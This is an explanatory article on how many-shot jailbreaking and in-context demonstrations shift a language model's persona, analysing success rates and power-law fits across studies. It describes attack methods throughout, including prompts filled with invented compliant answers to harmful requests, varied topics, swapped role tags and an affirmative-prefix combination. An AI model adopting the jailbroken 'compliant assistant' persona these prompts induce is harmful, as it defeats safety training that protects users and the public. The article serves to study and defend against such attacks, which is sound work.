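# How the number of examples in a prompt changes which character a language model plays

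## Characters, post-training and examples in the prompt

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program draws one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again, building an answer token by token. The answers usually sound like one kind of speaker. In a commercial chatbot that speaker is a polite AI assistant, but the prompt can change it. If the prompt already contains several questions with a narcissist's answers, the next answer is more likely to sound like a narcissist's too, and adding more examples generally makes this likelier still. Much of the interest in this effect comes from many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The effect also bears on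 how far training narrows the range of speakers a model will produce.

### Base models and demonstrations

Developers first pretrain a network, adjusting its weights until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads. This produces a base model. All sorts of people wrote that text, so the most likely next token depends on who is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A plausible continuation has to reflect that David wants the job and that Linda doesn't know this.

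A character, or persona, is a coherent pattern of answers that a model can produce, such as the default assistant, a narcissist or a historical figure. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more carefully as the set of traits, values and habits of style that persist across the documents of one speaker. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona, because the person and the situation together predict the writing. Saying that a model "plays" a character means that its output fits that character's pattern of answers.

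A base model has no particular tendency to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2025) notes that a base model might follow "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy, since lists of quiz questions are common on the web. One remedy is to put examples of questions with short correct answers in the prompt, so that the most likely continuation of a new question is also a short correct answer. This is called in-context learning, in which the output adapts to examples in the prompt while the model's weights stay the same.

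Each example, called a demonstration or shot, is a question-and-answer pair in which the answer fits the target character. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, uses pairs such as the question "Where were you born?" and the answer "I was born in Austria near the German border." This answer is harmless and true of many people, but a handful of such facts together point to Adolf Hitler.

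The AI assistant began as a character created by examples in the prompt. Marks and colleagues note that in 2021 Askell and colleagues got helpful replies by placing fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. That assistant existed only while the conversations stayed in the prompt.

### Post-training and the chat template

Post-training makes the assistant permanent by changing the model's weights. Lambert divides it into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers keep training the model to predict text, as in pretraining, but on conversations in which an assistant answers well. They usually score the model only on the assistant's words. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and developers shift the weights towards the preferred kind. They can do this through reinforcement learning, using a second model that predicts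 the preferences, or train directly on the pairs, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). The newest method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer to a problem, such as one in mathematics, and the model is rewarded if the answer is correct.

An instruction-tuned model is trained to act as an assistant through supervised fine-tuning, preference training or both. A reasoning model is further trained with reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before it answers. These labels cover many different training recipes. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used about 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the open Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used about a million. Some developers in 2026 train ten or more specialist models and then merge their skills into one.

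The Allen Institute for AI has released the cleanest material for comparing the training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, released with their training data and checkpoints, the saved weights from each stage. One base model branches into an Instruct version and a Think version. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so they differ mainly in their training data. The Think version learns from long written reasoning, and the Instruct version from short direct replies. A third branch, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The models accept prompts of up to 65,000 tokens, enough for more than a thousand demonstrations of fifty tokens each.

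Ettinger and colleagues mixed instruction data and reasoning traces into the last part of base training to prepare the model for post-training. A modern base model has therefore already been trained on many examples of the assistant, so it isn't a perfectly neutral starting point.

Post-training also ties the assistant to a format. A chat template turns a conversation into a single string of tokens, with tags that mark each message as the system's (the developer's standing instructions), the user's or the assistant's. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, stresses that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. The template normally ends with a tag that opens the assistant's turn, and the model's continuation is the reply. Without that tag, the model may continue the user's message instead. The tags differ even between models built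 on the same base model, and using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse.

Without the chat template, a language model often stops playing the assistant. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, without any chat formatting, a request for a poem about cats, it treated the request as part of a programming notebook and filled in the rest of the file.

Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, measured how much of the assistant's manner comes from the weights and how much from the chat template. He gave prompts that invite self-description to eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models of up to 9 billion parameters, and counted disclaimers of the "I'm just an AI" type. These appeared in 12% of answers from base models, 36% from instruction-tuned models without the template, and 53% from the same models with it. The template therefore accounts for roughly two fifths of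 the rise. Claims to feel or experience something appeared in 5.5% of answers from base models, 15% from instruction-tuned models without the template, and 1% with it. On these prompts, post-training made such claims rarer when the template was used and more common when it wasn't.

Work on variety in open-ended writing is consistent with this. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that structured chat templates reduce the diversity of topics and meanings in the output of instruction-tuned models. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) compared fourteen models' responses to a request for a metaphor about time, with and without a chat template. Nearly all the answers given with the template described time as a river or a weaver, while those given without it also included mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows. An experiment that compares a base model on plain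 text with an instruction-tuned model in its template therefore changes both the weights and the format, and the template may cause part of the difference it finds. The obvious control is Maczan's middle condition, which tests the instruction-tuned model on plain text.

### Selecting one character from many

One account is that post-training picks a character from a repertoire learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues call this the persona selection model. They don't claim the idea is new, and it goes back at least to 2022, but their version is explicit enough to argue with. In *the persona selection model*, pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over characters, including many hypotheses about "the Assistant", such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then acts as evidence, shifting weight toward the hypotheses that predicted the desired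 reply and away from the rest. The result is still a distribution, so text in the prompt can shift it further. On this view, an example in the prompt has the same kind of effect as a training example, but the effect lasts only for that prompt.

There is decent evidence that models acquire their range of characters before post-training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three instruction-tuned models answer questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average internal activations for each role. The roles differed mainly along a direction running from fantastical characters to analytical, professional ones, with the default assistant near the professional end. When the researchers pushed two base models along the corresponding direction, taken from their instruction-tuned versions, the base models began to complete phrases such as "My job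 is to" as a therapist or consultant would. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and can still be used to steer the model after post-training is complete.

Other findings fit less well with the idea that fine-tuning selects a persona learned in pretraining. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models fine-tuned only on stories about human characters. The assistant picked up traits from the characters, including arbitrary quirks such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger. Pretraining seems unlikely to have supplied a persona with that quirk.

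Marks and colleagues report a result that complicates the idea that post-training only chooses who speaks in the assistant's turn, because it also changed how a model predicted the user's words. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a human user is about to flip a coin, where heads means a pleasant task for the assistant and tails a harmful one. The model continued the user's turn with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while its base model gave the two words about equal probability. Lambert thinks that as developers use more and more computation for reinforcement learning, the view that post-training merely draws out what is already in the base model will hold only for light post-training.

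I would not want the disagreement to carry too much weight here.

Post-training may select a character or partly build one, but in either case Lu and colleagues found that it ties the model to that character only loosely. System prompts that assigned a harmful persona led to harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions alone. Such an instruction either works or fails, but an experimenter can add demonstrations one at a time and observe the effect of each.

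### Negative log-likelihood and success rate

Researchers track the change with two measures. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an answer is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns it, so a lower NLL means a more likely answer. The success rate is the share of sampled answers that a judge, usually another language model, counts as fitting the target character. For each number of demonstrations, for instance, Berczi and colleagues asked five questions twenty times each and had a model judge the 100 answers.

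Suppose the question is "Do you deserve special treatment?" and the only possible answers are yes and no. The target character is a narcissist, who answers yes.

| Probability of "yes" | NLL of "yes" | Expected successes in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 |

Between the first row and the second, the answer becomes a hundred times more likely and the NLL halves, but 100 samples would probably contain no "yes" at the first probability and might well contain none at the second. Between the last two rows, the success rate nearly doubles while the NLL falls by only 0.68. A plot of the success rate can therefore show a long flat stretch and then a sudden jump, even when the NLL declines steadily.

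The two measures diverge for longer answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the tokens' NLLs add up. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give a total NLL of about 4.5, or roughly one chance in ninety, even though each token was likely. Many papers therefore divide the total by the number of tokens. The NLL also measures the probability of one exact wording, while a judge accepts any wording that fits, so a model may be thoroughly in character and still give the test sentence a low probability.

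Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, computed the NLL of people's responses in psychological experiments, using transcripts from 208,021 participants. Instruction-tuned and reasoning models nearly always gave the human responses a higher NLL than their base models did. The average differences were small, 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, but for instruction-tuned Qwen models the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The models' top answers also matched the human ones less often after post-training, which greater determinism alone would not explain. Adding question-and-answer pairs about each participant's age, education and other characteristics before the transcript made almost no difference to the predictions, so a pair that describes a person does not guarantee answers like that person's.

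### Narrowing and the number of examples

An average NLL shows that some answers have become less likely, but not how easily a prompt can bring them back. If post-training narrows the range of characters, an instruction-tuned model should need more demonstrations than its base model before it answers as a narcissist or a historical figure. A plot of NLL against the number of demonstrations should show this difference. The instruction-tuned model's curve might start higher, because the character is initially less likely, or fall more slowly, because each demonstration has less effect. Researchers who fit a formula to the curve hope to use its parameters to distinguish these two kinds of narrowing.

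Berczi and colleagues propose testing a model's safety before release by counting how many harmless examples it takes to induce a harmful character. They also concede that much of what they observe is role-play, in which the model infers from the examples that the user wants an impersonation and supplies one. A low count could therefore reflect the model's skill at following implied requests as much as the instability of its default character.

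## The many-shot jailbreaking experiments

Adding hundreds of demonstrations to a prompt only became practical once models could read very long prompts. At the start of 2023, a context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, held about 4,000 tokens, or one long essay. About a year later, some models could take a million tokens or more, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a summary for general readers. In the full paper, *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used the extra room to study a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse.

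Rao and colleagues proposed jailbreaking models with demonstrations in 2023, and Wei and colleagues studied the idea, both using the few demonstrations that fit in a short prompt. Anil and colleagues tested hundreds. Their prompts present the demonstrations as an invented conversation and end with a new request. A "helpful-only" model, which developers have trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, wrote the invented answers. The researchers shuffled the question-and-answer pairs, so the conversation doesn't build up gradually. They needed access through a programming interface because the chat websites of the time didn't let users write the assistant's past replies.

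*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), a later paper on defences, describes the demonstrations as showing the "assistant" persona behaving in the jailbroken way. For harmful requests, then, the target character is a second version of the assistant, with the same role but different standards of conduct. This is an odd sort of character, and the model may be inferring it or just continuing a pattern of answers.

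### Test sets and models

The first test set consists of harmful requests. The helpful-only model generated about 2,500 questions for each of four categories, based on AI companies' usage policies, and the researchers reviewed 200 per category by hand. The results cover violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. The researchers gave Claude 2.0 about a dozen labelled examples and had it classify each reply as a refusal or potentially harmful. On 2,000 replies that people had labelled, it was right about 98% of the time.

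The second set contains yes-or-no questions about personality from a collection that Perez and colleagues published in 2022. Psychopathy is the main trait. The others are narcissism, Machiavellianism, a desire to acquire resources, and the belief that the ends justify the means. Each question has one answer that fits the trait, so no judge is needed.

For the third set, the researchers paired 568 harmless questions written by people, on subjects such as guitars and Cantonese opera, with insulting replies. A model that picks up the pattern answers the next harmless question with an insult. Claude 2.0 again judged the replies, this time on whether they contained anything rude.

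Anil and colleagues ran the psychopathy questions on five models: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. They ran most of the other experiments on Claude 2.0 alone. They left out Google's models, which didn't expose the probabilities needed to compute the NLL. All five models date from 2023, so their success rates are now mainly of historical interest and matter less than how the effect changes with the number of examples.

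To build prompts of different lengths, the researchers started with a long series of demonstrations and cut some off the front. The final question stayed the same at every length, so easier questions in the longer prompts can't explain a rise in the success rate.

### Success rates

Anil and colleagues give these success rates for Claude 2.0 on the harmful requests:

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
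|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Every figure is a multiple of 1/256, so each is probably based on 256 answers. That gives a margin of error of about six percentage points in the middle of the range, so the last change in the discrimination column may be noise. The top row amounts to at most three answers per category, and the judge makes mistakes about 2% of the time, so this test could not detect any effect from eight demonstrations.

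Claude 2.0 appeared to resist the attack when prompts were short, and Anil and colleagues think ordinary safety training was enough to stop that version. With longer prompts, the attack kept getting stronger up to nearly 70,000 tokens, with no overall plateau.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the harmful answers was already falling along a power law at the numbers of demonstrations where the success rate stayed close to zero. At 64 demonstrations, the NLL summed over all the tokens of each answer was still in the hundreds, although about a third of the requests in three of the categories succeeded. The model's answers to those requests were worded differently from the reference answers used to measure the NLL.

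On the personality questions, Claude 2.0 gave the answer that fits the trait close to 100% of the time when the prompt held more than 128 demonstrations. The paper reports similar results for psychopathy on all five models, though Llama 2's context window of 4,096 tokens limited how many demonstrations it could take. These scores are less impressive than they look because there are only two possible one-word answers, so a coin flip would fit the trait half the time. If a trait always called for the same word, a model could score 100% by repeating it.

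Insults took far fewer demonstrations. Claude 2.0 passed a 50% rate of insulting responses at around 8 demonstrations, though it took 256 to pass 90%. It needed somewhere between 64 and 128 to reach 50% on deceptive and discriminatory requests, and was still below 50% on violent or hateful ones at 205. Safety training probably pushed harder against instructions for violence than against rudeness, although a rude tone may also just be easier to pick up from examples. Either way, the number of demonstrations needed to move a model away from its default character depends on which other character they show, and it varied by a factor of ten or more within one model.

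### A second implementation

Another part of the same team repeated the experiment with separate code on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful behaviours. They used its 200 standard behaviours, took the demonstrations from answers that the benchmark's creators had released, and had GPT-4 judge the results. With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded on 31% of the behaviours. HarmBench's creators had tried other methods on Claude 2.0, and the best of those that needed no access to the model's weights had succeeded on 2%.

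Anil and colleagues call this an unofficial attempt at replication, which seems right. It rules out some kinds of coding error and some quirks of the home-made test set, but the same team ran both tests, so its expectations could have influenced both. The 31% figure is lower than the 46% average for the four categories in the table at 128 demonstrations. The two tests differ in their requests, demonstrations and judge, so it is hard to know what explains the gap. HarmBench's criterion is whether the answer displays the harmful behaviour or clearly attempts it, while the first judge checked for refusals, and that difference alone could explain part of the gap.

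### Demonstrations on a different topic

If a prompt contains a hundred compliant answers to discriminatory requests, those answers could come from an assistant that complies with everything or from one that is prejudiced but otherwise careful. A model that infers who is speaking has little reason to prefer the first explanation, so it might well refuse a request about deception. If the demonstrations cover violence, discrimination and illegal goods, a narrower explanation becomes much less plausible, and the model should comply with the request about deception too. A model that only copied answers to similar questions would have no answers about deception to copy in either case.

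Anil and colleagues ran this comparison on Claude 2.0. Demonstrations from the discrimination category alone failed to produce harmful answers to deceptive requests, but a mix from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations of deception itself. Wei and colleagues had found some carry-over between topics with short prompts, and this result suggests that variety in the demonstrations makes it possible.

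Deception was the favourable case. When the researchers held out each of the four categories in turn, the attack succeeded less often in most of them than with matching demonstrations, though success kept rising as they added demonstrations. In the HarmBench experiment, demonstrations from the target's own category also worked better, especially when there were few of them. Topic therefore matters even when the demonstrations are varied. If the model inferred only that the assistant was wholly compliant, the topic would make little difference.

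The main result could also arise without any inference about character. A broader set of demonstrations is more likely to include something that resembles the target request. Deception overlaps with fraud and other illegal activity, so the demonstrations may have covered part of the "unseen" category. Format may also explain the failed condition. In the paper's sample answers, the discrimination answer is a paragraph of argument, while answers from the other categories are numbered steps. A model that had learned to write argumentative paragraphs would be poorly prepared for a question that calls for a plan, whatever it had inferred about the speaker. A narrow set of demonstrations in the same format as the target answers would have been a better control.

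Variety has a similar effect on newer models. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, tested models that accept both images and text. They kept the number of harmful demonstrations at eight and varied how many categories of harm these covered. In the text condition, GPT-5.4 gave prohibited answers 26% of the time when all eight came from one category and 42% when each came from a different one. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 28% to 44%. Because the number of demonstrations stayed the same, the rise must come from their content. But using more categories also makes it more likely that one matches the target request. Anil and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding the target's category from the demonstrations.

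On balance, the topic tests suggest that the model is doing something broader than copying, but they don't establish that it has inferred a character. Every demonstration shows an assistant complying with a harmful request, and the test question is another harmful request. A model could learn a rule as simple as "answer whatever is asked" without representing anyone in particular. It would be stronger evidence if demonstrations of one trait brought out a different trait that the same character should have. Berczi and colleagues came closer to testing this by using harmless biographical facts.

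### Later models

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, measured how well the attack worked on several newer models before testing a defence. Without a defence, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave harmful answers to about 10% of HarmBench requests, and small open models did so far more often. A table in the paper and the accompanying text give different numbers of demonstrations for the small models' results. The table below compares some of these figures with the older ones and those of Zhang and colleagues.

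| Model | Requests | Demonstrations | Success rate | Judge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | The team's own | 205 | 39–73% | Claude 2.0 | Anil and colleagues |
| Claude 2.0 | HarmBench | 128 | 31% | GPT-4 | Anil and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 32 or 64 | 63.5% | Llama Guard 3 | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HarmBench | 32 or 256 | 39.5% | Llama Guard 3 | Chen and colleagues |
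| GPT-4o | HarmBench | 32 | 10.2% | Llama Guard 3 | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | SafetyBench, altered text | 12 | 46.9% | GPT-5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | SafetyBench, altered text | 12 | 50.5% | GPT-5 | Zhang and colleagues |

The success rates in the table fall sharply and then rise sharply, but neither change is good evidence that the safety of models changed. GPT-4o was tested with only 32 demonstrations, and at that number the attack succeeded against Claude 2.0 on only 4% to 18% of requests in the first test set. Better evidence of progress is that, at 256 demonstrations, Chen and colleagues reported success rates of only 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3 and 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anil and colleagues had briefed many developers on the attack, and some may have trained their models against it. Companies can also put filters around a model that researchers reach only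 through an interface, in which case a low rate describes the whole service and not just the model. Unlike Claude 2.0, the Gemini models can also reason before they answer.

The high figures for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash come from a different sort of experiment. Zhang and colleagues used adversarially altered text in both the demonstrations and the target request. Their requests also include legal, financial and medical advice, which many models would give fairly readily. With no demonstrations, GPT-5.4 gave prohibited answers 10.8% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 19.3%. But adding demonstrations while keeping everything else the same raised GPT-5.4's rate to 29.2% with four, 35.7% with eight and 46.9% with twelve, and the rate rose in all seven models in the study. So models released in 2026 still respond to this kind of evidence in the prompt, and can do so within a dozen examples.

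The choice of judge alone could produce gaps as large as any in the table. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored eight attacks on three open models in several ways. For attacks that use languages with little training data, the average success rate was 96.0% when a program looked for keywords and 2.7% when a language model graded the answers against a stricter standard. They also sent each request 100 times without any attack, and half of the requests succeeded at least once under the stricter standard. A success rate therefore also depends on how many tries each request gets, which makes comparisons between studies even riskier.

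These problems mostly don't affect comparisons within a single study, because the judge and the number of tries stay fixed as the demonstrations increase. In most of the newer results, as in the older ones, attacks succeed more often with more demonstrations, but there are exceptions. Chen and colleagues found that success against Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 64 demonstrations, and *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) reports success rates for Llama and Qwen models that go up and down from one condition to the next.

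## The power law and what its parameters mean

The formula that Anil and colleagues fitted describes the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the harmful answers. For n demonstrations it is

NLL(n) = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side is an average over many test questions. On the right, n^(−α) is a power law, meaning that multiplying n by a given factor shrinks the term by the same proportion however large n is. Halving the term takes four times as many demonstrations if α = 0.5 and twice as many if α = 1.

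C is the intercept and sets the height of the curve. At n = 1 the power equals 1, so the NLL is C + K. The exponent α sets how fast the NLL falls as demonstrations accumulate. If α is 0, they have no effect. K is the floor, the NLL that remains however many demonstrations the prompt contains. For a single question with a one-word answer, the floor caps the probability of that answer at e^(−K), so if K is 0.3, the model gives that answer at most 74% of the time.

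The names come from plotting the curve with logarithms on both axes. If K is zero, the plot is a straight line with slope −α, because log NLL = log C − α·log n. A positive K makes the line bend and level off.

The percentage of harmful answers doesn't follow a power law, though people often say that the attack's success does. The original wording makes this mistake easy. In their summary for general readers, Anil and colleagues wrote that the attack's "effectiveness" follows a power law, but the plot beside that statement shows the NLL. A rising power law would eventually pass 100%, and Claude 2.0's success rates depart from one well before that. On violent or hateful requests, the rate grew 3.5-fold between 32 and 64 demonstrations and 2.1-fold between 64 and 128, where a power law would give the same factor for both doublings.

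For one question with a one-word answer, the success probability is e^(−NLL). With C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0, that is 2% with 1 demonstration, 14% with 4, 37% with 16, 61% with 64 and 78% with 256. The chance of an answer that doesn't fit the character comes close to following the power law once that chance is small. At an NLL of 0.05, for example, it is 4.9%.

An average NLL can't be converted into a success rate this way. If a model gives the target answer to one question with probability 0.99 and to another with probability 0.0001, the average NLL is 4.6. On a single question with that NLL, the model would give the target answer 1% of the time, but its expected success rate over these two questions is about 50%.

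### Demonstrations needed to reach a target

With K = 0, the formula can be turned around to give the number of demonstrations that brings the NLL down to a target L:

n = (C/L)^(1/α)

A natural target is 0.69 (ln 2), where a one-word answer has a probability of one half. If the floor K is positive, L − K replaces L.

| C | α | K | Demonstrations needed for an NLL of 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | about 33 |
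| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | about 133 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | about 1,100 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | about 104 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | no number is enough |

Doubling C multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by 2^(1/α), which is four here. Halving α squares the number needed. This is why Anil and colleagues think a defence that only raises the intercept is a delay, and want one that lowers the exponent or raises the floor. They write that a unit increase in the intercept exponentially increases the demonstrations needed, which is right if "intercept" means log C, the height of the line on the logarithmic plot.

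The length of the delay depends on α, though. Doubling C multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by 16 at α = 0.25, and by 1,024 at α = 0.1. If α is small enough, a modest rise in C pushes the number needed past what any existing context window can hold.

### The value at zero demonstrations

At n = 0 the formula gives an infinite NLL, or a probability of zero, which no language model assigns to an answer. The intercept, C + K, is therefore the NLL after one demonstration, although Anil and colleagues describe it as a measure of the zero-shot probability, the one with no demonstrations. The zero-shot and one-shot values could differ greatly, because the first demonstration also shows the format and rough length of the expected answer.

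Their code runs the model once over a long prompt and records the NLL of every answer in it, including the first, which has no examples before it. The code doesn't show whether the plots label that first answer n = 0 or n = 1. If it is n = 1, the fitted C + K would be the zero-shot value after all. Anyone comparing intercepts between papers should check this first.

In an appendix, Anil and colleagues offer a second formula, the bounded power law, which has a sensible value at zero:

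NLL(n) = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

C + K is now the zero-shot value. The new parameter n_c is roughly the number of demonstrations at which the curve starts to bend downwards. Well below n_c the curve is nearly flat, and well above n_c it behaves like the ordinary power law, with C·n_c^α in place of C.

Suppose the zero-shot probability is 0.0001 (an NLL of 9.2), and let n_c = 4, α = 1 and K = 0. The NLL is 7.4 after one demonstration, 4.6 after four, 1.8 after sixteen and 0.54 after 64. Fitting the plain formula to the values at one and sixteen demonstrations would give an exponent of 0.5. For a second model with the same α but n_c = 16, it would give 0.23. The models differ only in how soon the decline begins, but the plain fit would make one appear to learn from demonstrations half as fast as the other. This error is a real risk when comparing a base model with its post-trained version,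 if the post-trained model's curve stays flat for longer and the experiment stops early.

The bounded form fitted the psychopathy questions well even at small n, on a family of models older than Claude 2.0. Anil and colleagues admit that it may fit better only because it has an extra parameter. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared the formulas on seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. It measured each formula's typical error in predicting the answer's probability, as a share of the average probability. The error was 16.8% for the plain power law, 16.4% for the bounded one and 16.0% for an S-shaped logistic curve in log n. Most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant.

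The two power laws differed more clearly in extrapolation. Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial data, fitted each formula to the first 5% of every curve and predicted the rest. The plain power law had an error of 6.2%, and the bounded one 11.4%. The bounded form is therefore riskier for forecasting from a few demonstrations, although it gives the better definition of a zero-shot value.

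### One-word answers and long answers

Anil and colleagues add up the NLLs of all the tokens in an answer. For yes-or-no personality questions, this amounts to the NLL of one word, and the plots use an axis running from 10 down to 0.001 or less to fit the values. Answers to the harmful requests run to several sentences, and their NLLs stay between about 560 and 400 in all four categories as the number of demonstrations goes from 1 to 64.

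This difference greatly affects the exponent. If K = 0, a fall from 560 to 400 over a 64-fold increase in demonstrations gives α = ln(560/400)/ln 64, or about 0.08, which is the most the plotted range allows. A one-word answer whose NLL fell from 10 to 0.01 over the same increase would have an exponent of 1.66, about twenty times larger. At α = 0.08, halving the NLL would take nearly 6,000 times as many demonstrations, yet Claude 2.0 was already complying with many of the requests with 64. The larger exponent therefore doesn't mean that the model takes on a psychopath's answers twenty times faster than a criminal adviser's.

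Most of a long answer's NLL probably comes from its exact wording, which stays improbable even when the model is fully in character, so that part belongs in the floor. Suppose wording contributes 400 whatever the prompt contains, and reluctance to comply contributes 160·n^(−0.5). The total is 560 at one demonstration and 420 at 64. A straight line through those two points on log-log axes gives an exponent of 0.07, although the reluctance term falls with an exponent of 0.5.

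In principle, the bend in the curve shows where the floor is. At eight demonstrations in this example, the true total is 457, while the straight line gives 485. But an experiment with a short range or noisy averages may not be enough to locate the floor. The exponent depends heavily on the floor, so an exponent for long answers means very little unless the floor is reported with it. For a fall from 560 to 400, a floor of 300 implies an exponent of 0.23, and a floor of 390 implies 0.68.

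Dividing the NLL by the number of tokens doesn't solve this. If every answer has T tokens, the division turns C into C/T and K into K/T and leaves α unchanged. It does stop a longer answer from having a higher intercept just because it is longer. If lengths vary, the average per-token NLL can also follow a differently shaped curve from the average summed NLL, because long answers dominate the summed average but count no more than short ones in the per-token average. Per-token figures are hard to compare across model families, because each family splits text into tokens differently. The summed NLL of a fixed text avoids that problem.

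The better remedy is to score only the part of the answer that depends on the character. Arora and colleagues did something like this by recording the probability of the relevant part of each response. Using one-word answers does this automatically, but it reduces a character to a series of yes-or-no choices.

### Format, topic and model size

Anil and colleagues used the insults to test how the prompt's format affects the curve. In separate versions, they swapped the user's and assistant's tags, translated the tags into a different language, and replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". Each change shifted the intercept substantially and left the slope about the same.

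The altered formats seemed to make the attack more effective. The researchers suggest that unfamiliar tags may take the prompt outside the range of conversations used in safety training, which would fit the evidence that post-training ties the assistant's manner to its template. They also computed the average difference between the model's internal activations at the user's tag and at the assistant's across 1,000 ordinary conversations, then replaced the tags with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange". Over the first few exchanges, the activations at "banana" came to resemble those at a user's tag, and those at "orange" came to resemble those at an assistant's. Changing the tags therefore doesn't disable the assistant's role for long, because the model infers from the conversation which tag marks which speaker.

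Combining the demonstrations with another jailbreak also lowered the curve. When the researchers added "Sure, here's a step by step response to this question" after every question, harmful answers became more likely at every prompt length they tried.

Topic appeared to matter little for the exponent. Anil and colleagues point out how similar it is across their four categories of harmful request, even though the content differs so much. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If K = 0, curves that stay between 560 and 400 must have exponents between 0 and 0.08, so the exponents would look similar whatever the model was doing. The same caution applies to the format experiment, since the summed NLL of the insults also stays above about 100.

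Larger models, by contrast, had larger exponents and needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given success probability. Anil and colleagues found this by comparing models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all further trained with reinforcement learning. By the arithmetic above, changing the exponent is the more powerful kind of change.

Their appendix has a formula that disagrees. The double scaling law adds the number of parameters, N, to the bounded form:

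NLL(n, N) = C_n·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α_n) + C_N·(1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

The first term depends only on the demonstrations and the second only on model size, so a larger model has a lower floor but the same exponent. The appendix calls this floor "the intercept", the term the main text uses for C. For models of up to 52 billion parameters, the double law fitted answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but it did not fit answers to the psychopathy questions.

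A hidden floor may explain part of the conflict. Suppose two models both have C = 2 and α = 0.5, but one has a floor of 1 and the other a floor of 0.1. Between 1 and 64 demonstrations, a straight-line fit gives exponents of 0.21 and 0.43, so the model with the lower floor appears to learn twice as fast. On tasks with long answers, where floors are high, showing that size changes the exponent therefore requires a fit that lets the floor vary. The double law breaks down on the psychopathy questions, where one-word answers leave little room for a floor from wording, so size probably does change the speed of learning there. But one finding on one kind of question is weak evidence for a general rule about size.

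### The same curve on harmless tasks

The same kind of curve appears when the demonstrations are harmless. Anil and colleagues gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 demonstrations from six ordinary question-answering tests, covering trivia, logic, common sense and similar subjects, and the NLL of the correct answers again fell roughly as a power law. For ordinary text, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) fits a power law to the initial decline in a model's prediction error as the model sees more of the preceding text. Later theoretical work starts from this pattern. For example, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses it to work out how fast evidence for a concept accumulates.

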